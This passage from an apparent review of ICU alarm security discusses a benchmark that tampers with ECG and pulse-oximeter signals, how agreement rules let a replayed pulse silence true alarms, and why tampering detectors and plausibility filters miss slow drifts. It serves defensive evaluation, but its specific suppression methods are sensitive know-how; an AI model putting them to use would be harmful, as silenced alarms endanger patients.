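*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) applies this paired design to ICU alarms. IoMT, the Internet of Medical Things, means networked medical devices. The recordings come from the 2015 PhysioNet competition, in which entrants had to separate true alarms from false ones.

*The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes 1,250 alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias, recorded on monitors from three manufacturers at four hospitals in the United States and Europe. At least two experts judged each alarm independently, and the organisers kept it only if a two-thirds majority agreed on whether it was true or false. They published 750 of the recordings and held back 500 for scoring. In the public set, 458 alarms were false and 292 true, but the proportion varied widely by type. Of 120 asystole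 alarms, 100 were false, compared with 8 of 139 alarms for extreme tachycardia, a very fast heart rate.

Each recording starts five minutes before the alarm. According to the competition's web page, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the event behind a true alarm begins in the last ten seconds before the alarm, and nobody labelled any abnormal rhythms earlier than that. An earlier window may therefore contain a real but unlabelled arrhythmia.

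Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used the 627 public recordings that had both ECG and PPG, of which 231 had true alarms. They cut the recordings into ten-second windows. To measure alarm creation, they chose up to two windows per recording that came before the alarm and were largely free of artefacts, which gave 1,173 clean windows. To measure suppression, they needed windows in which an alarm should sound, so they also altered up to three windows after the alarm in each recording with a true alarm.

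### Altering the copies

Four of the alterations are simple shapes. A spike lasts a few hundredths of a second, a frozen value holds the signal constant, a drift moves it steadily away from its true level, and an offset shifts it by a fixed amount. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins applied each shape at four strengths, once within a range plausible for that window, which they call false data injection, and once outside it.

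Replay replaced about two seconds of the signal with an earlier recording from the same patient or a different one. Heart-rate warping stretched or compressed four seconds of both signals by 5% to 35%, so that the heart seemed to beat slower or faster.

The researchers repeated the tests for three levels of attacker access. The attacker altered either the ECG or the PPG alone, altered both separately, or altered both in step so that the two signals still agreed. At each level, the researchers made between 33 and 38 altered versions of each clean window. The 39,882 altered windows in the PPG-only tests are not independent observations, because they consist of 34 versions of each of the same 1,173 clean windows.

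### Two reference alarms

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins wrote two models to turn altered signals into alarm decisions, using the competition's alarm definitions. Asystole means no beat for at least four seconds, extreme bradycardia means a heart rate below 40 for five beats in a row, and extreme tachycardia means a heart rate above 140 for 17 beats in a row. One model used the ECG alone. The other raised an alarm only when the ECG and the PPG both indicated the same type of alarm.

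They then checked both models on unaltered signals, using the window that ended at the moment of the original alarm.

| Alarm type | True alarms kept, ECG only | True alarms kept, agreement rule | False alarms kept, ECG only | False alarms kept, agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 88% | 65% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Extreme bradycardia | 85% | 56% | 42% | 0% |
| Extreme tachycardia | 82% | 20% | 40% | 20% (1 of 5) |

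The agreement rule removed most of the false alarms, but also many of the true ones. It can't sound unless the ECG indicates an alarm, so the table also shows how often the PPG agreed with a correct ECG alarm. It did so about two thirds of the time for bradycardia (56 ÷ 85), but only about a quarter of the time for tachycardia. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins explain that pulses are hardest to detect in the PPG when the heart is beating fast.

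The ECG-only model was much too noisy for a ward. It sounded on 15% of normal windows from before the alarm, which at one window every ten seconds would be nearly 1,300 alarms a day. Some of those may have been real arrhythmias that nobody had labelled.

### Which alarms changed

The table gives creation and suppression rates for each combination of reach and alteration.

| Signals altered | Alteration | Created, ECG only | Created, agreement rule | Suppressed, ECG only | Suppressed, agreement rule |
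|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | Replay | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 38.3% |
| PPG | In range | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 22.9% |
| PPG | Out of range | 0% | 5.5% | 0% | 44.7% |
| ECG | Replay | 6.0% | 0.2% | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| ECG | In range | 16.7% | 1.0% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| ECG | Out of range | 40.7% | 2.2% | 22.8% | 39.6% |
| Both, separately | Replay | 2.1% | 0.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% |
| Both, separately | In range | 16.7% | 13.9% | 11.6% | 18.8% |
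| Both, separately | Out of range | 40.8% | 37.2% | 21.8% | 29.9% |
| Both, in step | Replay | 5.7% | 0.7% | 32.4% | 47.9% |
| Both, in step | Rate warping | 7.5% | 3.1% | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Both, in step | In range | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Both, in step | Out of range | 40.3% | 36.7% | 23.4% | 28.3% |

The agreement rule prevents most false alarms when an attacker controls only the ECG. In-range changes created alarms in 17% of windows under the ECG-only model and 1% under the agreement rule. For out-of-range changes, the rates were 41% and 2.2%. The rule loses most of this protection when the attacker controls both signals. Out-of-range changes to both created an alarm in about 37% of windows, whether or not the attacker coordinated them.

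Replay was much better at suppressing alarms than at creating them, largely because of how the alarms are defined. Two seconds of ordinary heartbeats can't produce a four-second silence, but they can interrupt one. If a patient's heart stops for five seconds and a forged beat appears in the middle, neither remaining gap reaches four seconds. Rate warping can also suppress an alarm by interrupting the pattern that triggers it. At 150 beats a minute, slowing four seconds of a ten-second window by 10% lowers the rate in that stretch to about 136, leaving too few fast beats for an unbroken run of 17.

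Spikes had little effect. They created alarms in at most 2.1% of windows and suppressed 2% to 17% of alarms under the agreement rule, because adding or hiding one beat rarely changes a decision based on five or 17 beats.

An assessor shouldn't compare the two suppression columns directly, because they describe different sets of windows. The ECG-only model sounded on 125 of the original windows after true alarms, while the agreement rule sounded on only 47 of them, probably the clearer episodes. This may be why replaying the ECG silenced 36% of the ECG-only model's alarms but 25.5% of the agreement rule's, even though anything that stops the ECG from indicating an alarm also stops the agreement rule from sounding.

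### How one signal gets a veto

In the first and most important row of the table, an attacker who controlled only the PPG couldn't affect the ECG-only alarm, but could silence 38% of the alarms under the agreement rule by replaying two seconds of an old pulse. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins call this a power to veto alarms.

It follows from the logic of the rule. Write *E* for "the ECG indicates danger" and *P* for "the PPG indicates the same danger". The alarm sounds when

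*E* and *P*

are both true. To create an alarm, the attacker has to make both true, but to suppress one it is enough to make either false. Requiring agreement therefore makes forged alarms harder and forged silence easier. A rule that accepted either signal would have the opposite weakness.

Out of 100 true bradycardia episodes, the ECG-only model would catch 85, and tampering with the PPG would not change that. The agreement rule would catch 56, and PPG replay would suppress about 21 of those, leaving 35. (This rough estimate applies the 38% rate, which pools all three alarm types, to bradycardia alone.) On these figures, a hospital that used the agreement rule instead of the ECG-only model would lose 29 true alarms even without tampering, more than the roughly 21 lost to the attack.

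### Whether real monitors have the same weakness

The veto also appears outside this benchmark. In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues built a filter that uses arterial pressure to cancel ECG alarms. For an asystole alarm, the filter finds the longest gap between pulses in 17 seconds of the pressure signal and cancels the alarm unless that gap is longer than the monitor's limit. In tests on patients' recordings, it removed 93.5% of false asystole alarms. It also cancelled 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms, but no true alarms of other types.

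Unlike a plain agreement rule, this filter keeps tachycardia and ventricular alarms when the pressure signal is poor. Crude interference with that signal would therefore not silence them, but a replayed recording of healthy pulses would meet the filter's condition for cancelling them. The benchmark's 45% suppression rate for out-of-range PPG changes probably overstates the danger for filters like this one, but its replay result seems more likely to apply to them.

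One of the sample programs that Clifford and colleagues gave to competitors works similarly. It cancels an alarm if the pressure or PPG signal is high quality and shows a rate within the alarm limit. Even without an attack, it suppressed 14% of true alarms in the hidden test set. The winning real-time entry suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones, even though the scoring penalised suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as keeping a false one.

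Commercial monitors also combine signals, though manufacturers vary in how much they disclose about their methods. GE Healthcare's *Alarm Management* describes an algorithm that uses ECG, arterial pressure and pulse oximetry to reduce false alarms, but not what happens when these signals conflict. *Real-Time Fusion of ECG and SpO2 Signals to Reduce False Alarms*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, describes a method from the manufacturer Mindray that uses oximeter data to accept or reject arrhythmia alarms. It suppressed more than 60% of false life-threatening alarms and rejected no true ones, which is encouraging, but the test used genuine signals rather than manipulated ones.

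Mindray's *CrozFusion Clinical Information Leaflet* describes the rule in more detail, and this version of the rule is safer than the benchmark's. The software grades the quality of the ECG and PPG signals and does not intervene when both are good. In one of the leaflet's examples, a clear ECG shows ventricular tachycardia while the oximeter misses some of the pulses, and the alarm still sounds. Replaying a PPG while the ECG is clean would therefore probably not silence the alarm. When the ECG is noisy, the monitor takes the heart rate from the oximeter. An attacker with a forged PPG would have to wait for ECG noise or cause it, for instance by interfering with the leads as Foo Kune and colleagues did. This is harder than altering one signal but much easier than forging a convincing ECG.

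Interest in agreement between signals is still growing. Philips (2026) reports on ICU alarms that sound only when several sensors show related changes, such as ventricular tachycardia together with low blood pressure. A clinician reviewed every one of these alarms to find what share were true, but this method can't detect alarms that failed to sound. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, trained a network to relate the ECG to a plausible arterial pressure wave, which reduces the influence of ECG artefacts. The network scored 85.08 on a collection of ventricular tachycardia alarms, five points above the previous best.

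A learned alarm filter may let one signal suppress an alarm even if nobody programmed that rule. Outside medicine, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that altering one input could make standard multi-input models fail, even when the unaltered inputs were enough for a correct answer. Under such an attack, a model with three inputs did not necessarily do better than a model with one. The only way to find out whether a learned alarm filter has this weakness is to replay recordings with one signal altered at a time.

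### What the detectors noticed

A suppressed alarm would be less dangerous if a tampering detector caught the alteration. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested six general-purpose detectors trained only on normal windows. They also tested a simple check of whether the ECG and PPG were consistent, which compared the heart rate with the pulse rate and looked for a pulse within 80 to 600 milliseconds of each heartbeat.

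They measured AUROC by comparing each altered window with its own original. Comparing altered windows with normal windows from all patients raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, because the detectors were partly picking up differences unrelated to tampering. Pairing is therefore as useful for testing detectors as for testing alarms.

On this measure, the six detectors scored 0.50 to 0.55 for joint replay and 0.49 to 0.54 for rate warping, little or no better than chance. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal windows, they flagged 4.1% to 9.7% of the warped ones. Altering both signals without coordinating them was the easiest attack to detect, easier even than altering only one, with scores of 0.78 to 0.89 across all the alterations.

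The simple check's failure, with a score of 0.56, is more surprising because replaying only the PPG should disrupt its timing relative to the ECG. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins attribute the failure to natural variation in beat timing, which is large enough over ten seconds to hide two seconds of replay. They didn't test longer windows, which might help.

Ease of detection was also a poor guide to harm. With thresholds set to flag 10% of normal windows, the detectors found 89% to 98% of the longer out-of-range changes but no more than about 20% of PPG replays, even though replay silenced alarms almost as often as those changes did. Spikes were nearly as hard to detect as replay but had little effect on alarms. A detector's average score over all attacks is therefore a poor measure of patient safety, because it gives a harmless spike the same weight as a lost asystole alarm.

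Two other results look much better, but they concern different attacks. Wu and colleagues describe work by Cai and Venkatasubramanian, who used arterial pressure to detect altered ECG shapes with over 90% accuracy. In that work, the pressure signal was genuine and the attacker had changed the shape of the heartbeat, whereas a replayed heartbeat has a natural shape.

In *DSTAN-Med*, Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) report an AUROC of 0.951 and a sensitivity of 84.3% for detecting altered ICU vital signs. Unlike the six general-purpose detectors, theirs was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of attack. They also use "replay" to mean a single false value or a frozen reading, rather than a stretch of genuine recording, so the high score does not contradict the near-chance result. They altered one signal at a time, left coordinated attacks for later work, and measured detection but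 not the effect on alarms.

### Attack, fault or patient

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also trained a classifier on labelled windows to distinguish between attacks, sensor faults and genuine events. Its F1 score for attacks was 0.97, but that score alone does not establish that the classifier solves the problem.

The classifier recognised 2 of the 92 windows that contained genuine events. It called 71 of the others attacks and 19 faults, so on a ward it would report most cardiac emergencies as security incidents. It also called 40% of the fault windows attacks.

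The F1 score of 0.97 is largely due to the high proportion of altered windows in the test recordings. There were 6,392 altered windows, 92 event windows and, if faults were as common there as in the whole collection, about 850 fault windows. With those numbers, a program that labeled every window an attack would have an F1 score of about 0.93. In a hospital, where attacks are extremely rare, nearly all of that program's warnings would be wrong.

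To test whether the classifier had only learned that attacks came from before the alarm and events from after it, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins put attacks into the later windows too. Event recognition stayed close to zero. Adding more overlapping examples of events raised the F1 score for events to only 0.22, or 0.27 with a change in how training weighted the classes. They point out that some confusion with faults is unavoidable because drifts and frozen values imitate faulty sensors, but this doesn't explain why the classifier mistook real arrhythmias for attacks.

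Identifying which signal the attacker had altered was easier on average, with 86% accuracy. For replay attacks, accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How much weight the suppression figures can bear

The veto follows from the logic of an agreement rule, regardless of the experiment's size, but the percentages depend on the sample of 47 original windows. Up to three windows came from each recording, so the sample could represent as few as 16 recordings. With two replays per window, the 38% for PPG replay is 36 of 94 altered windows, and the 48% for joint replay is 45 of 94.

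If the 47 windows are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 24% to 52% for PPG replay and 34% to 62% for joint replay. The true uncertainty is larger because windows from the same recording resemble each other. The figures are good evidence that replay can silence a substantial share of alarms, but they give little support to the claim that joint replay silences more of them than PPG replay alone.

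The 47 windows are also a selected group, because only an alarm that sounded can be suppressed. Before any tampering, the agreement rule missed 35% of true asystole alarms and 80% of true tachycardia alarms. Neither reference alarm was a commercial product, and neither covered ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, which together made up more than half of alarms in the competition.

The test probably makes the attacks look weaker than they could be. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins fixed every alteration in advance, so the attacker never adjusted one in response to an alarm. The replays were also short, and a longer one might have covered an entire episode.

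The ten-second window, by contrast, may overstate suppression. A ward monitor keeps checking, so if a patient's heart rate stays at 30, a brief replay may only delay the alarm until the altered stretch has passed. To keep the monitor silent, the attacker would have to go on replaying. A test of a real product should therefore use long recordings and report whether each alarm sounded and how late. No published study has repeated the suppression measurements on a commercial monitor.

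### From a false alarm to a wrong treatment

Harm depends on what staff do after an alarm, which even a correct creation rate does not measure. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, observed 20 intensive care nurses in a simulated ward with actors as patients. The monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure, first for one patient, then for a second and a third, and finally on all six monitors at once. The actors said throughout that they felt well.

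While alarms were starting for one new patient at a time, a few nurses voiced doubts, but none stopped trusting the monitors. Once alarms were sounding for all six patients, 12 of the 20 nurses realised that the readings were wrong, and two of those 12 corrected treatment they had already given. Of the other eight, four stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and four went on giving treatment that would have harmed a real patient.

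The simulation was short and stressful, with about a minute and a half between the earlier alarms, and a colleague who knew about the attack gave hints near the end. Nurses might do better with more time and worse without the hints. The order of events is more informative than the exact numbers. Forging one patient's readings convinced everyone for a while, but six simultaneous emergencies were an implausible coincidence that revealed the attack.

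An attacker might not need many forgeries to double a patient's daily critical ECG alarms. Aboukhalil and colleagues counted about three such alarms per patient per day, of which 57% were true. At the benchmark's 17% creation rate, altering the ECG in 20 ten-second windows would add about three more. An attacker has far fewer opportunities to suppress alarms, because on those figures a patient has fewer than two true critical alarms a day, and the attacker must be altering the signal when one occurs. Willing and colleagues did not test how nurses respond when an alarm fails to sound.

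## Checking inputs and detecting tampering

The nurses in the simulation had no warning that the readings might be false. Software can provide that warning by checking each reading before the alarm model uses it. The checks that need the least computation run first. They test the message's format, time stamp and place in the sequence, then whether the value is possible, whether it has changed too fast, and whether it agrees with other signals. A learned tampering detector then examines the readings that pass. A check that runs inside the bedside monitor will miss a value that someone changes on the network.

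| Check | Catches | Lets through | Innocent causes of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, time stamp, sequence | Missing, repeated or badly formed messages | False values in a well-formed message | Wrong clocks, network delays, typing errors |
| Possible range | Impossible values | Any believable false value | Movement, extreme but real illness |
| Rate of change | Sudden jumps | Slow drifts, frozen values | A sudden arrhythmia, a sensor put back on |
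| Agreement between signals | Changes to one signal's rate or timing | Coordinated changes, changes that keep the timing | Unequal delays, detached leads, an inflating cuff |
| Learned detector | Large or unusual patterns | Replayed genuine signals | Artefacts, real cardiac events |

### Format, time stamp and sequence

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 140 and an attacker wants the alarm model to receive 125, just below the default limit of 130 in the San Francisco units. A format check would reject a forged reading with the wrong unit of measurement or a missing field. If the monitor numbers its messages, a deleted reading leaves a gap and a copied message repeats an old number. Time stamps can serve the same purpose. *Analysing multi-perspective patient-related data during laparoscopic gynaecology procedures* used an anaesthesia machine's time stamps to find missing data and put messages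 back in order.

These checks don't stop an attacker who changes 140 to 125 in transit and leaves the message's number and time stamp alone. Someone who can write whole messages can also give an old heartbeat a current time stamp. Preventing this requires cryptographic proof of where the message came from.

Hospital clocks also cause many false warnings. Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues (2022), in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, cite a survey of more than 1,300 medical devices at four hospitals that found inaccurate timekeeping throughout. In another study they describe, the clocks on a video camera and a records server drifted apart by about half a second an hour. At that rate, a check that rejects readings more than ten seconds old could start rejecting every genuine reading within a day. Resynchronising a clock can also make its time stamps jump, which looks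 like missing or repeated data.

Times that staff type in are less reliable. An Australian drug and alcohol service found that 8.9% of its admissions were recorded as starting after they ended. A deterioration model that uses the patient record would therefore need a check on the order of events that allows for a good deal of human error.

### Possible range and rate of change

A range check compares each value with fixed limits. For bedside ICU data, Hasan and colleagues set these at 20 to 300 beats a minute for heart rate, 50% to 100% for oxygen saturation and 4 to 70 breaths a minute for breathing rate. These limits would reject the toothbrushing patient's 162 breaths a minute, an innocent artefact, but accept the false heart rate of 125 and both the 84% and 96% saturation readings.

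A heart rate or breathing rate of 0 is outside the range, but a monitor should report it when the heart or breathing stops. A range check that discards "impossible" readings could therefore suppress the most urgent alarms. It should mark these readings as suspicious and still pass them on.

Rate-of-change checks can use tighter limits, because most patients' readings are fairly steady. In most of the ICU recordings examined in *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models*, heart rate changed by at most about 10 beats a minute and blood pressure by at most about 20 mmHg. With a limit of 5 beats per reading, a jump from 140 to 125 would trigger a warning. But the attacker could spread the same change over ten readings, in nine steps of about 1.7 beats each, and stay well within the limit. A frozen reading would also pass, so a separate check has to look for values that stay constant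 for too long.

Arrhythmias can cause large, rapid changes in heart rate and blood pressure, so a limit strict enough to catch most tampering will also flag some of the events the alarms are meant to detect.

Chromik and colleagues found in their review that many alarm filters also grade signal quality, especially when checking heart-related alarms. These grades help identify loose electrodes and movement, but they are of little use against replay because an attacker can choose a clean recording.

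### Agreement between signals

The next check compares the ECG with the PPG, since both follow the same heart. If the attacker lowers only the ECG rate to 125, the pulse rate from the finger clip stays at 140. The check can also look for a pulse shortly after each heartbeat.

Several methods use such comparisons successfully against artefacts. The review *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* describes a method that checked blood pressure alarms against the ECG and rejected 98.2% of false alarms but only 0.2% of real ones. According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, the pressure-based filter by Aboukhalil and colleagues removed 59.7% of false alarms across several types of rhythm alarm. However, an attacker can choose changes that the comparison does not detect.

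Ugwuabonyi and Perkins built a check that compares ECG with PPG. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal windows, it caught only 16% of the longer out-of-range changes, which the learned detectors caught easily. Many of those changes altered the height of the signal but not the timing of the beats. The check also flagged 24% of windows with artefacts or false monitor alarms, compared with 5.6% of normal windows.

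Equipment delays can make the comparison fail even when both signals are genuine. Goodwin and colleagues cite a monitor that displayed arterial pressure 900 milliseconds late and the PPG 1,400 milliseconds late. The half-second difference is almost as wide as the 80-to-600-millisecond range of delays that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins accepted. Wireless transmission can delay an ECG by up to 5 seconds and a PPG by up to 8, and the delay varies with interference and network load. The documentation for MIMIC-II, a large public collection of ICU data, warns users not to compare its waveforms with one another for a similar reason. A hospital would have to measure the delays on its own equipment before choosing limits.

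Comparing heart rate with the oximeter's pulse rate is less sensitive to delay, but monitors average both rates. One Philips module calculates heart rate from the last twelve beats, while oximeters use their own averaging periods. After a sudden change in rhythm, the two rates can disagree for several seconds without any fault or attack.

Routine care can cause a mismatch as well. *Physical Noninvasive Attacks on Photoplethysmogram by Computer Controlled Blood Pressure Cuff* (Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack that makes pulse peaks disappear from the PPG by squeezing the upper arm. An ordinary blood pressure cuff on the same arm as the finger clip would probably have a similar effect each time it inflated.

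Dismissing a mismatch between signals that comes from the patient would be the most dangerous mistake. In some cardiac arrests, the ECG still shows regular electrical activity while the heart pumps no blood. The detector in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography* raises an alert when the pulse signal has shrunk by about two thirds and its quality stays poor for ten seconds. A sensor that has come off could produce the same pattern, so a mismatch is a reason to check the patient before the equipment.

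### Detecting altered heart tracings

Researchers have built more precise versions of the agreement check for particular patients. Cai and Venkatasubramanian first used separate detectors for the shape of the heartbeat and its timing. Wu and colleagues note that the timing detector compared the ECG with both arterial pressure and breathing. It needed five minutes of data to reach a decision, which is too slow for many alarms.

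Cai and Venkatasubramanian's later detector, described in *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (2018), turned three seconds of ECG and arterial pressure into an image of how the two varied together. For each of 33 people, they collected one set of images from ten minutes of genuine signals, and a second set that combined the person's pressure signal with other people's ECGs. They then found the main patterns in each set. The detector rebuilt each new image once from the genuine patterns and once from the mismatched ones, and assigned it to the set that gave the closer match.

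The detector missed 1.14% of substituted ECGs from people new to the detector and 1.77% of artificial ECGs designed to imitate the patient's own. It also flagged 3.78% of unaltered snippets, or 6.04% when the researchers used the ECG to check the pressure signal instead of the other way around.

The low miss rates assume that the attacker can't tamper with the pressure signal and has no earlier recording of the patient. Cai and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that the first assumption is strong. The second excludes replay of the patient's own heartbeats, which an eavesdropper on an unencrypted network could record. The detector also needs retraining as the patient's condition changes, which in an ICU may happen within hours.

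A detector that uses only the ECG does not need a trusted second signal. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, recorded ECGs from 54 volunteers during everyday activities. They replaced parts of each four-second segment with another person's ECG and smoothed the joins over a few samples. Their best networks were about 98% accurate when a segment contained one large replaced piece and over 99.5% accurate when it contained many small ones.

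More pieces mean more joins, so the networks may have learned to recognise the joins rather than the foreign heartbeats. Deshpande and colleagues proposed a separate identity check for segments replaced as a whole, which have no joins. It would not help against an old recording of the same patient. The volunteers were also mostly young and healthy, and an ICU patient's own ECG may change more in a day than theirs did.

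### How learned detectors work

Most learned detectors train only on normal data, so their designers don't have to predict what an attack will look like. Three common designs measure deviation from normal data in different ways.

A reconstruction detector is a neural network that compresses a window of readings into a short summary and then rebuilds the window from it. Because the network has practised only on normal windows, it should rebuild them well and others badly. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the readings and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the rebuilt values, the score is the total squared error,

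(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)².

The program issues a warning when this exceeds a threshold.

A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from the previous ones and divides the error by its usual size. Suppose it predicts a heart rate of 140, with a usual error of 3. A reading of 125 would be off by 5 times the usual error and would probably trigger a warning. But if an attacker lowers the readings by 1.7 beats per minute at a time, each forecast is based on readings that are already too low, and every error may look normal. Adding up small errors in the same direction can reveal the drift.

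An isolation forest makes no forecast. It describes each window by a few features, such as its average and its variability, then repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window soon ends up alone, while a typical one takes many splits to separate from its neighbours. The program repeats this with a few hundred random sets of splits. If *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate a window and *c* the number expected for typical data, the score is

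2^(−*h*/*c*),

which is closer to 1 for unusual windows.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested all three designs. At the threshold meant to flag 10% of normal windows, the detectors caught 38% to 68% of the longer changes that stayed within a plausible range but failed on replay and rate warping.

With thresholds set to flag 5% of normal windows, the isolation forest flagged 29% of windows with confirmed artefacts, while the five neural networks flagged 4% to 9%. These networks can reconstruct a flat or clipped signal very easily, so they scored it as more normal than a heartbeat. This reduces false warnings about detached leads, but a frozen signal may go undetected.

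Real illness caused false warnings too. At the thresholds that gave each detector its best F1 score, all six flagged genuine cardiac events more often than normal windows. Each flagged between 20% and 71% of the events.

Training a detector on one patient might reduce such errors. In *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast eight vital signs for one person. They summarised its forecasting errors in 18 features, such as the size of the errors and whether two signals had stopped moving together, and trained a classifier on labelled attacks. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 94.3% and flagged 3.6% of clean windows. An isolation forest that used the same forecasts flagged 35.1%.

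The forecasts were only 7.4% more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, and a simple threshold on their errors flagged nearly every clean window. The classifier's better performance seems to have come mostly from the labelled examples and the 18 features. But the data came from one person, and the classifier was tested on the same five kinds of synthetic attack it had trained on. The 3.6% is promising for the method, but it is little evidence of how often the method would raise false warnings for other patients.

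### DSTAN-Med

DSTAN-Med, which Hasan and colleagues published in May 2026, also learns from labelled attacks. It takes 15 consecutive readings of six signals. One part of the network compares the signals with one another, a second compares moments in time, and a third looks for short local patterns. Removing only the first part lowered sensitivity from 88.6% to 79.4%, and removing only the second lowered it to 76.7%.

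The researchers tested it on three datasets. No public dataset contains real attacks on medical devices, so they added synthetic spikes, frozen values, drifts and offsets to one signal at a time. The table compares its sensitivity on the weakest version of each attack with that of TranAD, the strongest other detector they tested.

| Dataset | DSTAN-Med | TranAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs of 3,643 ICU patients (PhysioNet 2012) | 73.3% | 65.6% | 7.7 points |
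| 22,317 ICU waveform records (MIMIC-III) | 72.5% | 64.2% | 8.3 points |
| Wearable sensors on 15 healthy people (WESAD) | 68.2% | 60.8% | 7.4 points |

The gains are consistent across different kinds of data, but they may not all come from the network's design. TranAD normally learns without labelled attacks. In the tests by Alkhammash and colleagues, even a simple classifier trained with labels beat the best detector trained without them by about 26 F1 points, though the classifier also used the 18 features. A fairer test would give both networks the same labels.

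For a mixture of attack types on the PhysioNet data, DSTAN-Med had 84.3% sensitivity, and 91.2% of its warnings were correct (its precision). The precision partly reflects how common attacks were in this test. Under the published procedure, every reading has a 5% chance of starting an alteration that lasts up to 20 readings. If all types and strengths are equally likely, about 68 of every 100 windows contain an altered reading. The detector would then raise about 57 correct warnings and 5 or 6 false ones. With only 32 clean windows, its false-alarm rate would be roughly 17%. The true rate may differ if the mixed test used another procedure, but the 91.2% precision doesn't apply to a ward where attacks are rare.

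The windows are also short. Hasan and colleagues reduced the MIMIC-III waveforms to 25 readings a second, so a 15-reading window lasts 0.6 seconds. At a heart rate below 100 beats per minute, that is less than one full heartbeat, which is too short to compare heart rate with pulse rate.

### A filter that can cancel correct warnings

After the network has flagged a window, DSTAN-Med applies a plausibility filter to reduce false warnings. The filter cancels the warning if every signal is within its possible range and has changed by no more than a set amount since the previous reading. The heart rate limit is 5 beats per reading. A warning therefore survives only if

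the network flags the window *and* at least one reading is out of range or has jumped.

The simple range and rate checks would have flagged any such window anyway. With the filter on, the learned network can remove some of the checks' false warnings, but it can't catch anything the checks miss.

The drift from 140 to 125, for example, moves about 1.7 beats per reading and never leaves the possible range. If the network correctly detects it while the other five signals are steady, the filter cancels the warning and the heart rate alarm stays silent. Even the strongest drift in the researchers' tests, four standard deviations over 20 readings, would pass, because with a standard deviation of 15 beats it moves 60 beats in 19 steps, or about 3.2 per step.

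As written, the formula also checks only the latest reading in the window. Suppose one reading jumps to an impossible value and the next returns to normal. The spike stays in the 15-reading window for 15 successive decisions, but the latest reading shows a jump in only the first two. The filter could cancel the other 13 warnings even though they are correct.

Hasan and colleagues argue that attackers can't exploit this because they would have to deceive the staff while keeping every reading in range and every change small. They believe this would take knowledge of the patient's current state that someone on the network doesn't have. But the attacker in their threat model can intercept the readings and knows the plausible ranges. An attacker who can read the true value of 140 can subtract a little more from each reading without any clinical knowledge.

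Their second argument is that the filter raised precision by about four points with a negligible loss of sensitivity. This is the better evidence, but sensitivity oddly rose from 88.4% without the filter to 88.6% with it. A filter that only cancels warnings can't increase the number of attacks caught, so the small rise may come from comparing separate training runs. The 88.6% also differs from the 84.3% reported elsewhere for mixed attacks on the same dataset.

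The loss may have been small because the filter seldom found all six signals steady. The researchers set its limits for 25 readings a second, but the PhysioNet data contain vital signs taken at irregular and much longer intervals. A patient's breathing rate can easily change by more than the limit of 2.5 between two such readings, and one such change stops the filter from cancelling anything. In the waveform data, an ordinary heartbeat can exceed the ECG limit of 0.5 millivolts per reading. On a monitor that reports a smooth heart rate every second, all six signals might be steady most of the time, and the filter would cancel far more.

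Alkhammash and colleagues likewise criticise DSTAN-Med for relying on plausibility limits when an attacker can choose plausible values. An assessor could settle this by running the detector on slow drifts with and without the filter, and counting the correct warnings that the filter removes. It would be safer to count an implausible reading as extra evidence of tampering, without taking plausible readings as proof that nothing is wrong.

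### How many warnings a ward would receive

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used ten-second windows that started every five seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a detector running this way makes

86,400 ÷ 5 = 17,280

decisions per bed. If it flags 5% of normal windows, it produces 864 false tampering warnings per bed per day. The four units in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* averaged 123 to 157 alarms of every kind, and only 5 to 11 of those were technical alarms. Emergency departments have more technical alarms, with medians of 34 to 89 per monitor per day in the three hospitals that Johansson and colleagues studied, but still far fewer than 864.

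Detectors with lower false-alarm rates would still give hundreds of false warnings a day. When Ugwuabonyi and Perkins set thresholds for a 5% rate, the six detectors flagged 1.5% to 3.9% of the normal test windows, which would be about 260 to 670 warnings a day. The 3.6% rate reported by Alkhammash and colleagues would give 622 with the same number of windows a day. Cai and Venkatasubramanian, who thought "a few false alarms" acceptable in exchange for catching attacks, reported a rate of 3.78%, which comes to nearly 1,100 a day with a decision every three seconds.

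Software would normally merge warnings that occur close together, so a flagged window need not become a separate alarm. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, for example, counts at most one alarm per eight-hour block. The same rule would limit tampering warnings to three a day. But at a 5% rate, each block would contain about 288 false flags, so all three warnings would appear almost every day whether or not there was an attack.

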